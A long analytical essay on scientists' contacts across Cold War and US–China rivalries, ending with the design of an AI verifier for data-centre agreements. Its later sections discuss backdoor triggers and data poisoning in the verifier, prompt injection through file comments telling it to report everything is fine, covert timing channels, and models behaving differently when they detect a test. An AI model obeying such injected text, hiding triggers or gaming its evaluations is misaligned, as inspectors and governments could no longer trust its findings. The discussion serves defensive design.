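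Scientists' influence is clearer when leaders follow advice they did not want. In the early 1980s one of the heads of the Soviet missile industry proposed putting interceptors into orbit. The Soviet leadership had asked scientists, including Velikhov, to review such ideas. The scientists stressed how vulnerable the systems would be, and the country did not build them. Their advice went against a powerful industry, but it also saved a great deal of money, so a leader short of funds may have welcomed it. Haas added that experts whom leaders bring in for political reasons sometimes go on to steer policy in directions the leaders had not intended. Velikhov's seismic stations are close to an example of this, if Gorbachev really did suggest dropping them.

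### Whether politics did the work

A more serious objection is that Soviet politics changed in the 1980s for reasons that had little to do with scientists, and that this change explains both why the Americans got in and why people believed them. Brooks and Wohlforth make the strongest case of this kind in *Power, Globalization, and the End of the Cold War* (2000). They argue that economic decline put more pressure on Soviet foreign policy than most scholars had realised, and that the effects other writers credit to new ideas largely reflected that decline. The more clearly a shortage of money favours one policy, the less it matters which adviser proposes it. They paid special attention to Soviet hardliners, a sensible way to separate the two causes, because the hardliners felt the economic pressure but resisted the new ideas or never encountered them.

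Their argument explains well why Gorbachev wanted to slow the arms race, but less well why he let an environmental group from New York set up seismometers near his main test site, which saved him no money. It also doesn't easily explain the influence scientists had before he came to power. Von Hippel reports that talks between the American and Soviet academies of sciences helped persuade Moscow to stop testing anti-satellite weapons in August 1983, when relations were terrible. He was close to the people involved, so his account should be treated with some caution, but the missile defence treaty is an older and better documented example.

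Politics plainly decided where the scientists could go, and this is clearest from times when politics changed but personal trust did not. When Soviet testing resumed in February 1987, the scientists in Kazakhstan had to switch off their instruments, though they were the same people as the month before and trusted each other as much. After 2014, the American and Russian laboratory veterans' work together stopped even though they were still friends.

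What people believed afterwards depended on what the visitors found, not on access itself. Gorbachev's government opened both the Krasnoyarsk radar and the Sary Shagan lasers to much the same group of visitors. Only the laser visit cleared Moscow of suspicion, because the radar was in a location the ABM Treaty prohibited. If the warmer mood of the late 1980s were the whole explanation, both visits should have helped Moscow.

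Personal ties also had to exist before the politics turned, even if they might be of no use for years. The physicists started talking in 1983, when none of the Americans had any idea that Gorbachev would come to power. *Hard Problems, Soft Answers*, a master's thesis at American University on the nuclear programmes of the 1990s, likewise found that contacts from before the end of the Cold War were among the biggest reasons for the programmes' early success. It also found that the scientists' influence faded once the Russians among them lost resources and bureaucratic interests divided the group.

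### Who tells the story

Most of what we know about these episodes comes from people who were proud to have taken part. Joseph Rotblat, one of Pugwash's founders, wrote many of its histories. In 1972 Mikhail Millionshchikov, who led the Soviet group, credited Pugwash proposals with six treaties, including the 1963 test ban and the Non-Proliferation Treaty. He was writing to his Academy's governing body to justify continued support. The 2026 article by von Hippel, Sagdeev and Cochran is careful, but they were participants describing their own success, and they wrote it to encourage younger physicists.

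Scholars have made the bias worse by studying what people remember. Cross (2013) complained in *Re-thinking Epistemic Communities Twenty Years Later* that most research on such communities looks narrowly at groups of scientists and relies on single cases. A fairer test would start from a complete list of proposals, visits and joint projects, including those that failed, and count how often they changed a government's position. Evangelista's work in the Russian archives partly corrects this problem, since officials writing in 1963 or 1985 had no reason to support what a physicist would later claim in a memoir.

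An archive search is unlikely to find every case in which a host fooled an honest visitor, because a visit stays on record as a success if nobody discovers the deception. The known cases therefore probably make scientific witnesses look more reliable than they are.

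## Contacts between AI scientists of rival states, 2023–2026

Since 2023, senior AI scientists from China and the West have met to discuss how to keep advanced AI under human control, and they have agreed on several texts. The American and Chinese governments resumed their own talks on the subject in 2026. As far as is publicly known, no American or Chinese team has tested the other country's unreleased models, so neither government has data comparable to the recordings that seismologists brought home from Kazakhstan.

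### Four meetings

The most prominent unofficial meetings are the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), held in Oxford in 2023, in Beijing and Venice in 2024, and in Shanghai in July 2025. The best-known participants are Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who work in Canada and helped invent the methods behind today's AI, and Andrew Yao of Tsinghua University in Beijing. All three have won the Turing Award, the highest prize in computer science.

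In Beijing the participants agreed on "red lines" that no AI system should cross, such as copying or improving itself without human approval or helping anyone build weapons of mass destruction. The Venice statement, which appears in Noema's *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good*, proposed how governments might enforce these limits. Developers would have to show their own authorities that their systems would not cross the red lines. An international body could later verify that each country was enforcing the rule, and countries could make access to their markets depend on compliance. The signatories also wanted experts and safety authorities to set up incident reporting.

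These statements are weak evidence of what either government intends, because a government risks almost nothing by letting a professor sign one. They are stronger evidence about the scientists, who evidently describe the danger in the same terms. The physicists who discussed missile defence in the 1960s had the further advantage of being able to work through their main argument on a blackboard. Nobody can yet show in that way whether a particular AI system will escape control.

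### Whom the scientists can reach

Velikhov could argue with Gorbachev in private, but there is no public sign that Yao or Xue Lan, another signatory, has pressed a policy on Xi Jinping in person. Yao does have high standing in Beijing, and Xi sent him a public letter of praise in June 2024. Xue has chaired a committee of experts that advises the Chinese government on AI governance.

In *Is China Having an AI Safety Debate?*, Lee (2026) judges that the Chinese researchers who worry about extreme risks have far less authority than the security and industrial ministries. Lee works for an American think tank devoted to technological competition with China, but a September 2026 essay by Chen Yixin, China's minister of state security, supports the judgement. The essay covered six kinds of AI risk, starting with hostile forces using faked audio and video to stir up unrest. Its remedies included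 stronger Party leadership and more home-grown technology. Western participants in IDAIS have no easier access to the White House. Before his talks with Xi that month, President Trump wrote that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is".

The nearest equivalent to Cochran's environmental group, the NRDC, may be Concordia AI, a safety organisation in Beijing. *Chinese AI Safety Group Visits Bay Area to Discuss Risks* (Maxwell, 2026) reports that a Concordia delegation briefed staff at OpenAI's San Francisco headquarters in October 2026, and that Google DeepMind has joined discussions that Concordia hosted. The Americans especially wanted to know whether China would consider slowing down if the United States did. Concordia could tell them what Chinese researchers think, but it doesn't build frontier models and cannot promise that anyone else will slow down. The NRDC had no nuclear weapons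 either, but it could ship its own seismometers to monitor nuclear tests.

Hecker's counterparts today are the heads of AI companies. One of them, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, proposed in September 2026 that developers coordinate to slow development, and the Chinese foreign ministry dismissed the idea as "fearmongering". Hecker could ask the Russian laboratory directors his questions in person, so they could admit a problem without embarrassing their government.

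Scott Bessent, the treasury secretary, is the American closest to Mikhailov's position. He leads the trade negotiations with China and has also promoted the AI talks. Few people in Washington could plausibly call him soft on Beijing. Like Mikhailov, he has other business with the rival country, so a sceptic might wonder what he would trade for a deal.

### Shared texts and separate tests

The largest joint product is the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, 2026), a review of published research that drew on more than 100 experts. Its advisory panel has members nominated by 29 countries, the UN, the OECD and the European Union. According to the commentary in Equitable Futures' *Disappointed But Not Surprised*, China backed this edition and the United States declined to. The contributors ran no experiments together, but officials in Beijing and Washington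 can now consult the same account of what researchers have found.

In April 2025 more than 100 researchers, including Chinese academics and staff of the leading American companies, met in Singapore. They produced the Singapore Consensus, a list of research priorities for assessing risks, building trustworthy systems and controlling them after release. Earlier contacts had also produced texts, but laboratories could use this one to decide what to work on next.

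Government institutes have tested models together, without China. In November 2024 the United States hosted the first meeting of an international network of AI safety institutes, whose ten members included Britain, Japan and Singapore. In 2025 several members jointly tested two open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, in ten languages, including Mandarin.

| Contact | Chinese and American roles | Result | Joint testing? |
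|---|---|---|---|
| IDAIS, 2023–25 | Scientists from both | Four statements | No |
| Singapore Consensus, 2025 | Researchers from both | Research priorities | No |
| Safety institutes, 2024–25 | American founding member, no Chinese member | Test results | Yes, without China |
| International AI Safety Report, 2026 | Experts from both; only China backed it | Review of evidence | No |
| Government talks, 2026 | Officials from both | Agreement on an incident channel | No |

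Chinese and American academics often co-author AI papers, so some have certainly run safety experiments together. But there has been no joint test that either government asked for or would feel bound to take seriously.

Each country can also test some of the other's models without the other's help. In 2025 the US government's AI testing centre examined models from the Chinese company DeepSeek, which publishes their weights. It found that agents built on the most secure DeepSeek model were on average 12 times as likely as leading American models to follow malicious instructions meant to divert them from their task. The centre belongs to the Commerce Department, which also restricts chip sales to China, so a Chinese reader would have reason to doubt the figure. But a Chinese engineer can download the same model and run a similar test, just as Los Alamos built a copy of Pavlovskii's generator.

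This works less well in the other direction, because the best American models cannot be downloaded and neither OpenAI nor Anthropic offers its services in China. Also, no one can learn from a published model what a company is training in private, which is what a government would most want to know.

Choosing a topic for joint work is difficult because safety research can help a rival. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (2025) considers the risk that a project will advance harmful capabilities, leak secrets or give a partner a chance to do damage. It favours work on verification methods and shared protocols. Tests of whether a model can help someone make a biological or nuclear weapon are among the riskier choices, because the questions may contain sensitive information.

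### Laboratories with customers

The weapons laboratories of the 1990s belonged to their governments and had nothing to sell to the public. Once Yeltsin and the American energy secretary had agreed, Hecker and Belugin could sign contracts. An AI company needs its government's permission too, but it must also consider shareholders and competitors. If it lets a rival examine its safety training, it may reveal how it makes its product useful.

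Even American companies find it hard to agree to test each other's models. OpenAI and Anthropic each tested the other's public models in 2025, but *The US and China Begin a Dialogue on AI* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that they only nearly agreed to do something similar in 2026. The two companies have the same government and their staff have many mutual acquaintances, so an agreement between either of them and a Chinese company would be much harder to reach.

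Testing a model also gives the tester a chance to copy it. An inspector allowed to ask unlimited questions could use the answers to train another model, a technique called distillation. The same conflict between inspection and secrecy arose over CORRTEX, which had to be close to the bomb to measure it. The conflict matters more for AI because a White House memo has accused Chinese entities of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal American AI, according to Axios' *Trump aims to defy gravity with Beijing friendship summit* (2026).

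Many AI scientists have studied or worked in the rival country, which gives them a large advantage over the bomb designers, who sometimes knew each other only from publications for decades. Yao taught at Princeton for 18 years before he moved to Tsinghua, and Ya-Qin Zhang, another Chinese signatory of the IDAIS statements, spent much of his career at Microsoft. They don't need a workshop to learn how the other side thinks. But a security officer may regard the same career as a risk, as Chinese American scientists learned at Los Alamos in 1999.

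The Chinese and US governments are both making contact harder. The *Wall Street Journal* reported in early 2025 that Chinese authorities had told leading AI researchers and entrepreneurs to avoid travelling to the United States. In July 2026 Chinese technology firms refused to meet visiting advisers to the US Congress (Razdan 2026, *Chinese tech firms' 'snub' to US Congress advisers highlights growing AI caution*). The advisers arrived as the US government was accusing the Chinese company Moonshot AI of improperly using Anthropic's models. The United States restricts sales of advanced chips to China, and in November it signed a declaration with nine allies to secure the AI supply chain against China.

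### What the two governments have agreed

American and Chinese officials held talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024 and then let them lapse for two years. Trump and Xi agreed to resume them in Beijing in May 2026. On 20 September Bessent proposed a system for the two countries to alert each other to AI incidents, and the negotiators kept chip controls out of the discussion, according to Stanciuc's *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (2026). The Chinese commerce ministry called the session the first AI dialogue within the two countries' trade consultations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI, to maintain close communication* (2026). Six days later the two governments announced that they would set up the channel, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*.

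They left the details for a meeting in November. Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account linked to China's state broadcaster, spoke to a leading participant in the unofficial dialogues and to people close to the negotiations. It listed what still needed settling, including what counts as a serious loss of control, how quickly a government must report one, and what happens if it doesn't. Bessent said on 10 November that he also expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

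Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. In the official Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi calls for coordination against AI's safety risks and for keeping AI under human control. The account includes no remark about AI from Trump. On 24 November, the Chinese outlet Caixin published a column by Gilad Abiri (2026) with a caption that still described the next round as due that month. No public report of that round seems to have appeared by early December.

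An incident channel would give each government information that it could only partly check. A warning would usually be believable, since few governments would invent an embarrassing accident, though one might exaggerate a real one to persuade a rival to slow down. Silence would be much weaker evidence that nothing had happened, because a company might not have told its own government about an incident, or the government might have decided not to report it.

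China also wants the United Nations to be the main forum for AI governance, a position its foreign ministry repeated in Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026). Washington has shown little interest. The American speaker at a UN dialogue that summer was a working-level adviser who emphasised adoption and economic growth, according to Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*.

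OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and China's Zhipu were among the companies that joined the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, announced at a summit in Seoul in 2024. The signatories promised to set out how they would handle severe risks from their most advanced models. Lee notes that Zhipu was the only Chinese company among the original signatories, though Chinese firms later joined a domestic pledge. Unlike the NRDC's 1986 agreement, the commitments did not let either side measure anything on the other.

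### Is it mostly talk?

Former American officials argue that the government talks are worth having because they show Washington where Chinese AI is advancing and where it is vulnerable (Chow, 2026, *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*). Hecker had a similar reason for wanting to see the Soviet weapons complex. The argument is a good one to use in Washington, though awkward for Beijing to hear. Yuyuan Tantian had already warned that safety talks might become another way to contain China (Thorbecke, 2026, *The Art of (Not) Making an AI Safety Deal With China*). Thorbecke would judge the talks by whether each side learns what the other fears and how it is responding, a modest standard that the talks could meet without any inspection.

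The unofficial dialogues may already have had some effect. The Venice signatories asked for incident reporting in 2024, and the two governments agreed to a version of it two years later. This is weak evidence, because hotlines are an old idea and the officials could have thought of one themselves. A better argument for the dialogues is that they keep people acquainted while official relations are bad. R. David Edelman, whom the think tank Brookings interviewed in *From Geneva*, has taken part in a dialogue on AI and national security for seven years, including the two years when the governments held no talks on AI.

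Neither government has agreed to slow anything down, open a laboratory or let the other side measure anything, but sceptics could have said the same about the physicists in 1985. Von Hippel's group met Velikhov in November 1983, and the first American seismometer started recording near the Soviet test site two years and eight months later. IDAIS has existed for only slightly longer than that. The physicists, however, were dealing with an accusation that seismometers could help to test. One of Washington's main complaints about Chinese AI companies is that they steal, and a joint safety test would not settle whether they do.

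## What someone vouching for an AI verifier would have to show

If Washington and Beijing agreed that certain data centres would run only approved AI models and train no new ones, each government would need someone to check the other's data centres. The records that could show whether a data centre complied include customers' conversations and the models themselves, which no host would hand to a rival. The two governments have no such agreement, but there is some demand for verification tools. According to Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*, leading figures from all the major AI developers asked the US government on 28 July 2026 to support tools for deliberately pacing AI development. Amodo is an engineering firm that builds such tools.

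The job needs monitoring equipment to record what the computers did, and an AI verifier to read the secret records and report only a finding, such as "no training took place". In a warhead detector, a simple program could produce the finding, because it only had to compare a mass of plutonium with an agreed limit. But deciding whether thousands of lines of code amount to a disguised training run takes judgement, so some designers want an AI system to do it.

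### Recording what a data centre did

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes six ways to check on large-scale computing. Three are technical: security features inside the chips, devices that intercept data travelling between chips, and sensors that measure things like power use. The other three are whistleblowers, interviews with staff, and spying. The methods that rely on people need little preparation, but a determined state could probably get round the technical ones until engineers have done much more work on them.

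Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, give one of the more detailed designs. It works like this:

1. A gateway device intercepts everything that enters or leaves the data centre by cable. It overwrites the parts of each message where the host could hide extra information.
2. The device computes a hash of the data, a short fingerprint that changes completely if a single digit of the data changes. Nobody can work backwards from the hash to the data.
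3. Only the hashes go to the inspector. An optical splitter sends the host a copy of the same signal, so the host can recompute the hashes and confirm that nothing else got out.
4. The host stores the original data. Later the inspector picks hashes at random, and the host has to produce the matching data inside a secure facility, where other computers check it.

The design does not require a processor that both sides trust. The splitter is only fused glass, which either side can examine under a microscope. Cankaya writes in *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* that this matters because nuclear researchers have tried for three decades to build electronics that rival states would both trust, and have succeeded only with extremely simple chips. Researchers have shown that a manufacturer can sabotage a chip by changing the impurities in its silicon, without adding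 any circuits, and that even an electron microscope would probably miss the change.

Cost should not be an obstacle. Cankaya estimates in *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps* that tapping the outside cables would add less than 0.01 per cent to the price of a data centre, and that tapping the much busier cables between the chips would add roughly 0.2 to 1.5 per cent.

Nobody has built the gateway yet. Amodo is assembling a pilot system on one rack of Nvidia processors that reruns a sample of the work to check whether the results match. Lucid Computing's *Building an adversarial testbed for AI verification in Europe* describes a test on two servers, with 16 processors between them, at a government-funded research institute. The institute's specialists will attack the equipment without showing Lucid their plan, and the results will be made public even if they are bad. Lucid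 concedes that "this is not a treaty-grade verification stack". It also cites Amodo's review of the field, which grades the security of the rerunning computers and the installation of taps as "not on track". These low grades are fairly believable because both firms would profit from optimism.

The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) is more hopeful. It finds that states could verify many agreements without speculative technological advances, though some would need major investment. That is compatible with the poor grades, since engineers can know how to build something without having built it. But no device on a declared data centre's cables can reveal an undeclared data centre elsewhere.

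### Reading the secret records

In *Agentic Witnessing*, Rowstron (2026) describes a working AI verifier. The host keeps its files, and an AI system running in sealed hardware requests them one at a time. The inspector sends the system questions, which it may answer only with True, False, Unsure or Error. Rowstron tested it on the published code of 21 computer science papers, treating the code as if it were secret. The questions included whether the code implemented the system described in the paper. As a control, he gave the verifier code from the wrong project, and it could tell that code from the right code.

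The prototype mostly shows that the procedure works. For difficult questions it sends material to a commercial model such as GPT or Gemini, so the host has to trust that model's owner with some of its secrets. A Chinese host would be unlikely to accept this. Running a smaller model inside the sealed hardware avoids the problem, but its judgments will be worse.

Another prototype, *auditor in a box tools for third party auditing*, uses a model that anyone can download. The host and inspector first sign a plan that fixes the questions, the program and the form of the answer. The answer can be a single yes or no. The host can appeal a finding by submitting further evidence to the same machine.

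An AI verifier would replace a human go-between such as the Livermore physicist at Burghfield in 2008. Baker and colleagues point out that inspectors can wipe an AI system's memory afterwards, which they cannot do with a person. But a government would want assurance on five points before relying on such a machine.

### The agreed model

An AI model is a very long list of numbers, called weights. The two sides can hash the weights file they have agreed on, and the inspector can check whether the file in the machine has the same hash. *Attestable Audits* (2025) describes a prototype that produces signed proof of which model ran and which test it took.

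Proving that a particular answer came from that model takes more work. Computers round numbers as they add them, so the same model can give slightly different results if the additions happen in a different order. In Cankaya's solution, the host records a few details, such as the type of chip and how many requests it processed together, so that another computer can repeat the arithmetic exactly.

This first assurance is therefore nearly all mathematics, and engineers from both countries could check it in an afternoon. But a hash can only show that a file is the one both countries agreed on, so somebody still has to vouch that it was a good choice. In the same way, the inspectors in Norway could follow a container from room to room without knowing whether it had ever held a warhead.

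### A trigger that testing will not find

The country that trained the model might have taught it to answer "True" whenever a certain phrase appears in the files. The obvious precaution is to test the model on many random inputs. If a fault shows up on a fraction *p* of inputs, the chance that *n* random tests all miss it is

chance of missing = (1 − p)^n

For a fault on one input in a thousand and 3,000 tests, this is 0.999^3000, or about 5 per cent. The result does not depend on how large the model or the data centre is, which is why designers like random checks so much. It depends heavily on how rare the fault is:

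| How often the fault appears | Chance that 3,000 random tests all miss it |
|---|---|
| 1 input in 100 | Practically zero |
| 1 in 1,000 | 5% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 74% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 99.7% |
| Only with one secret five-word phrase | Practically 100% |

If the saboteur chose the five words from a list of 10,000, there are 10^20 possible phrases. Even a billion random phrases would have only a 1 in 100 billion chance of including the right one. Ordinary use tends to reveal accidental faults, but it won't reveal this one if the saboteur chose a phrase that never comes up.

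It also doesn't help to build ten copies and let the inspectors take some home, as the Los Alamos scientists proposed for warhead detectors. Copies of a model are identical, so a trigger in one is in all of them.

The alternative is to look inside the model. *Securing deep third-party frontier AI evaluations* argues that testing from outside cannot reliably find hidden mechanisms, and proposes a way for outsiders to study a company's model without copying it. An AI verifier is an easier case because it need not be secret, so both countries could study it for as long as they liked.

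They might not understand what they found. Nobody can yet fully explain how a large model turns its weights into answers, and Cankaya lists detecting hidden triggers among the open research questions. An honest expert today could say "we looked hard and found no trigger", which is a much weaker assurance than a matching hash.

The two sides could also train the verifier together and rerun random stretches of the training to confirm that the model came from the declared data. But that data could still contain the trigger, spread over a few thousand harmless-looking documents. Baker and colleagues list detecting data designed to fool such reruns as an unsolved problem, so for now keeping the trigger out depends on the people who collect and filter the data.

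Ordinary bias is easier to catch. The two sides could give the verifier the same records twice, once labelled American and once labelled Chinese, and compare the verdicts.

A reader commenting on *auditor in a box* suggests using five models from five countries and releasing only what a majority supports. The comment was about leaks, but voting would also weaken a trigger. If each model independently had a 10 per cent chance of containing one, the chance that at least three did would be about 0.9 per cent. But the models would not be fully independent, because developers train on much the same internet data and some probably copy each other's models. A trick that fools one may therefore fool several.

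### Whose chip it runs on

Most of the prototypes rely on a trusted execution environment, a sealed part of a processor that even the computer's owner cannot read. At startup, the chip hashes the program it has loaded and signs the hash with a key that the manufacturer built in. Anybody can check the signature and learn exactly which program is running. *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (2026) sets six requirements for a private AI judge and finds that, of the approaches it compares, only its own, which also depends on sealed hardware, meets them all.

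The signature is only as trustworthy as the chip's manufacturer. If the chip is American, the Chinese government has to believe that American intelligence has not tampered with it or obtained the key. *Auditor in a box* says that users can run the system on Amazon's computers if they both trust Amazon, but that a US–China version would need much more careful thought. MIRI is an American institute that wants international limits on AI, and its paper *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance* calls the difficulty of auditing hardware the biggest problem.

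Since no hardware exists that neither side controls, Cankaya proposes using hardware from each side. Three small clusters of computers would run in the host's data centre, cut off from every network. The host would trust one, the inspector another and a third party the last, and they would come from different suppliers. All three would receive the same records, and no finding would leave the room unless their results matched. Each government would then need to trust only its own cluster.

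Under this arrangement, a host that is about to be caught can make its own machine give a different result, turning a clear finding of guilt into a technical dispute. Cankaya would treat conflicting results as grounds for an investigation but doesn't say what the investigation would involve. The governments could let the third machine break the tie, but both would then depend on whoever built it.

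Joint tests can show that the clusters give the same answers to the same questions. People have to vouch for the rest, including who installed the machines, who guarded the room and whether each country's chip suppliers are loyal.

### Eighty bits

The fourth assurance mainly concerns the host, whose secrets are at risk. Rowstron's filter blocks everything except the four permitted answers. One answer out of four carries log2(4), or 2 bits of information, so a session of 40 questions reveals at most

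40 × 2 = 80 bits

That is far too little to copy a model. Rowstron also considers it too little to reveal a 256-bit encryption key, which is true of one session, but four sessions could reveal 320 bits. The host would therefore need to limit the total as well as the amount per session.

Counting bits also does not measure their value. "Does this company train its models with method X?" takes one bit to answer, but a competitor might pay a lot for the answer. The host therefore needs a say in which questions are asked. In *Enabling Verifiably-Scoped Monitoring through Large Language Models and Trusted Compute*, both parties sign the list of questions in advance and must sign again to change it. Someone who knows the business must still judge which questions are harmless.

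A dishonest machine could also send information by timing its answers or by using false alarms as a code. Rowstron suggests making every answer take the same time, such as 20 minutes. Cankaya would set a limit on the number of faults and investigate if the machine exceeded it.

Lawfare describes a demonstration in which the non-profit group OpenMined, the UK AI Security Institute and Anthropic inspected a program together and then ran it on data that each kept private from the others. Experts can read every byte of such a program, which they cannot do with a human inspector. But all three participants wanted the demonstration to succeed, and none was a rival government.

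### When a party tries to fool it

An AI verifier has to read the host's files, and the host can put instructions in them. A comment in the code might tell the reader to ignore all errors and report that everything is in order. A human inspector would disregard this, but language models sometimes obey. Rowstron accepts that the system cannot keep such text out without reading less of the evidence. Instead, the system relies on a tamper-proof record of everything the AI read, so that the host cannot later deny planting the instructions.

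Rowstron's design would deter a company better than a government. Only the host can unlock the detailed record, so the design relies on a court being able to order the host to do so. No court can give the Chinese or American government such an order. A treaty would need to give someone else a second key, or treat a refusal to unlock the record as a violation.

Making the model public helps both sides look for triggers, but it also helps a host that wants to cheat. The host can keep testing wording on its own identical copy until it finds some that fools the model. The inspector's side could run the same tests and fix the weaknesses it found, but the host could still cheat by using a single weakness the inspectors missed.

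The natural way to measure a verifier's judgement is a joint examination, in which each side plants violations among ordinary records and counts how many the verifier finds. If the verifier catches all 300 planted violations, the formula for random tests gives 95 per cent confidence that it misses fewer than 1 per cent of violations of that kind, but a cheat would naturally try another kind.

The model may also behave differently when it is being tested. Models sometimes write during a test that they think they are in one. Suppose a new version of the verifier makes fewer mistakes in tests than the old one, but also mentions more often that it thinks it is being tested. It may have become better at judging or better at recognising tests, and nobody could tell which from the score alone. Asking the model about its standards would not settle this, because a model can state a rule correctly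 and still break it.

The Russian AVNG machine, with its open and secure modes, raised the same doubt. The best remedy for an AI verifier is probably to test it only during real inspections. Inspectors could keep planting violations in them, so that the model can't reliably tell when it is being tested.

False alarms need as much attention as missed violations. A verifier that wrongly flags one record in a thousand would accuse even an entirely honest host about three times in 3,000 checks. *Auditor in a box* argues that the wrongly accused party always has evidence that would clear it, so appeals can resolve basically any dispute. That seems too confident, because an engineer may have deleted the evidence for an innocent reason. After repeated false alarms, officials would turn to their own experts to decide whether to believe the machine or the people defending the host.

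### Who could vouch

Experts vouching for an AI verifier would need to understand it, be free to report bad news, and have access to somebody who makes decisions. It would help if they also had something to lose by being wrong.

| Candidate | Skill | Independence | Access to leaders | What they would lose by being wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company researchers | Highest | Low, since employers sell AI | Good through their chief executives | Their employer's business, perhaps their jobs |
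| Academics | High in theory, less experience with the largest systems | Fairly high, depending on funding and country | Patchy | Reputation |
| Government institutes | High and growing | Low in the rival's eyes | Best | Budget, careers and their government's trust |
| Scientists from third countries | Varies | High if their country is really neutral | Weak in both capitals | Their country's standing as a go-between |
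| An international body | Would need to recruit | Highest on paper | Formal, through member states | Its reason for existing |

Researchers at AI companies know most about how a developer could hide a training run from an inspector. But they would be vouching for equipment that might restrict their employer or expose a competitor, so they are better suited to designing and attacking it than to certifying it.

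Academics can publish their methods for others to check. Some have also known people on the other side for years. CISS, a centre at Tsinghua University, has held 14 rounds of talks on AI and security with the Brookings Institution since 2019, but few of the participants could take a chip apart.

The national institutes look best placed to convince their own governments, because governments have mostly believed their own people. There are already proposals to give them the work. IFP, a Washington think tank, wants CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, to lead a verification consortium jointly with industry. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) would put a verification project inside one of the Energy Department's national laboratories, which include Hecker's Los Alamos.

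An institute also has an incentive to be too suspicious. If it clears a rival that turns out to be cheating, its leaders will probably lose their jobs, but if it accuses a rival unfairly, no one may ever find out. American officials had the same incentive when they estimated the yields of Soviet nuclear tests in the 1980s.

Third-country scientists would be most useful for running the third cluster. Baker and colleagues expect hosts to find it easier to trust a third party not to steal their secrets, but note that a third party would take longer to set up and would lack a great power's intelligence services. As a compromise, they suggest that a national verification office hire citizens of other countries to conduct interviews. Britain has the expertise, and *The UK's next AI bet should be AI verification* urges it to take the lead. The paper's author runs Amodo and would benefit if Britain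 did. Beijing might also hesitate to call Britain neutral, because Britain shares warhead designs with the United States.

An international body would be the most natural choice to vouch for an AI verifier, if one existed. *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance* (Krawec, 2026) looks for AI equivalents of 24 tools that the International Atomic Energy Agency uses. A public database of open information about AI development scored high for feasibility because researchers could set it up without permission. A compulsory inventory of the hardware in each data centre scored low because it requires an authority that can demand it, an obstacle an AI verifier would also face.

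The most serious gap is in China. Cankaya's *All hands on deck to build the datacenter lie detector* reports on a meeting of about 40 specialists in Berkeley, California, who judged that a community working on AI verification for treaties was "essentially nonexistent" in mainland China. China certainly has people with the necessary skills in chips and cryptography. But if none of them has worked on the problem, the Chinese government has no expert of its own to ask, and an American expert's assurance will not be enough.

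So no single candidate is enough. The most promising arrangement is for each country's institute to certify the machine to its own government, while scientists from a third country run the tie-breaker and academics publish the methods.

### A proposal for a joint experiment

Amodo names the Joint Verification Experiment of 1988 as a model for this work. No government has publicly proposed an AI counterpart, so what follows is only a sketch of how one could work.

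Each country would set aside a small cluster, perhaps 16 processors, on its own territory. The clusters would run only downloadable models and public data, so they would hold nothing worth stealing. Engineers from both countries would agree on a design for the gateway and the AI verifier. Each country would bring its own computers for the checking room, and a third country would supply the last set.

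The host would then run ordinary work for a month, producing perhaps 30,000 records. Its engineers would hide 300 violations among them, such as a training run disguised as a chatbot service. They would list the violations in a file and give the inspectors its hash before starting, so that nobody could change the list later. The host would reveal the file only after the inspectors had published their findings. The list would serve the same purpose as the host's knowledge of the yield in 1988. If the verifier flagged one in a thousand legitimate records, the inspectors would also have about 30 false alarms to sort out.

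Afterwards the two countries would swap roles. In a final round, each would hand over several versions of a small model, some containing a secret trigger, and see whether the other could tell which ones. Both would probably do badly, but the round would still be useful because each government would learn from its own people how far it could trust an assurance that a model has no secret trigger.

The two sides should agree in advance to publish everything, as Lucid's testers have, and to announce no conclusions before the results are out. The 1988 experiment had neither safeguard.

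A July 2026 article from the Carnegie Endowment raises a good objection, arguing that binding agreements between the two countries are probably impossible for now. It recommends "AI safety in parallel", in which each country makes progress separately. The experiment could begin that way, with each country testing the shared design at home against its own specialists, publishing the results, and exchanging visits only if relations allowed it.

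Others doubt that better equipment would help much. Planned Obsolescence's *total research transparency would be nice* describes Plan A, a scheme from the AI Futures Project under which the United States and China would jointly regulate frontier AI. In *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, Friedman replies that monitoring can detect a violation but cannot give either state a reason to stay in the agreement as their relative power changes. He adds that inspections can serve as cover for spying. Both points are right, but a small experiment with public models would give spies little to find. It would also require much less of the two governments than Plan A, which by his account would cover about 99 per cent of the world's AI computing.

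The experiment could also become an excuse for delay, as CORRTEX was for some American officials. AI companies in both countries might prefer years of tests to a limit on their work. A fixed end date would reduce this risk a little.

Publishing the failures would teach cheats where the verifier is weak. Baker and colleagues suggest opening some methods to public attack and keeping others secret, so that a cheat can never be sure which other methods are in use. That is sensible for a treaty, but the secret methods would add nothing to the other side's confidence.

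Size is the hardest objection to answer. The bombs of 1988 were close to the 150-kiloton limit the two governments were arguing about. But sixteen processors are a tiny fraction of a frontier data centre, which may have 100,000, and Lucid admits that nobody has solved how to scale up.
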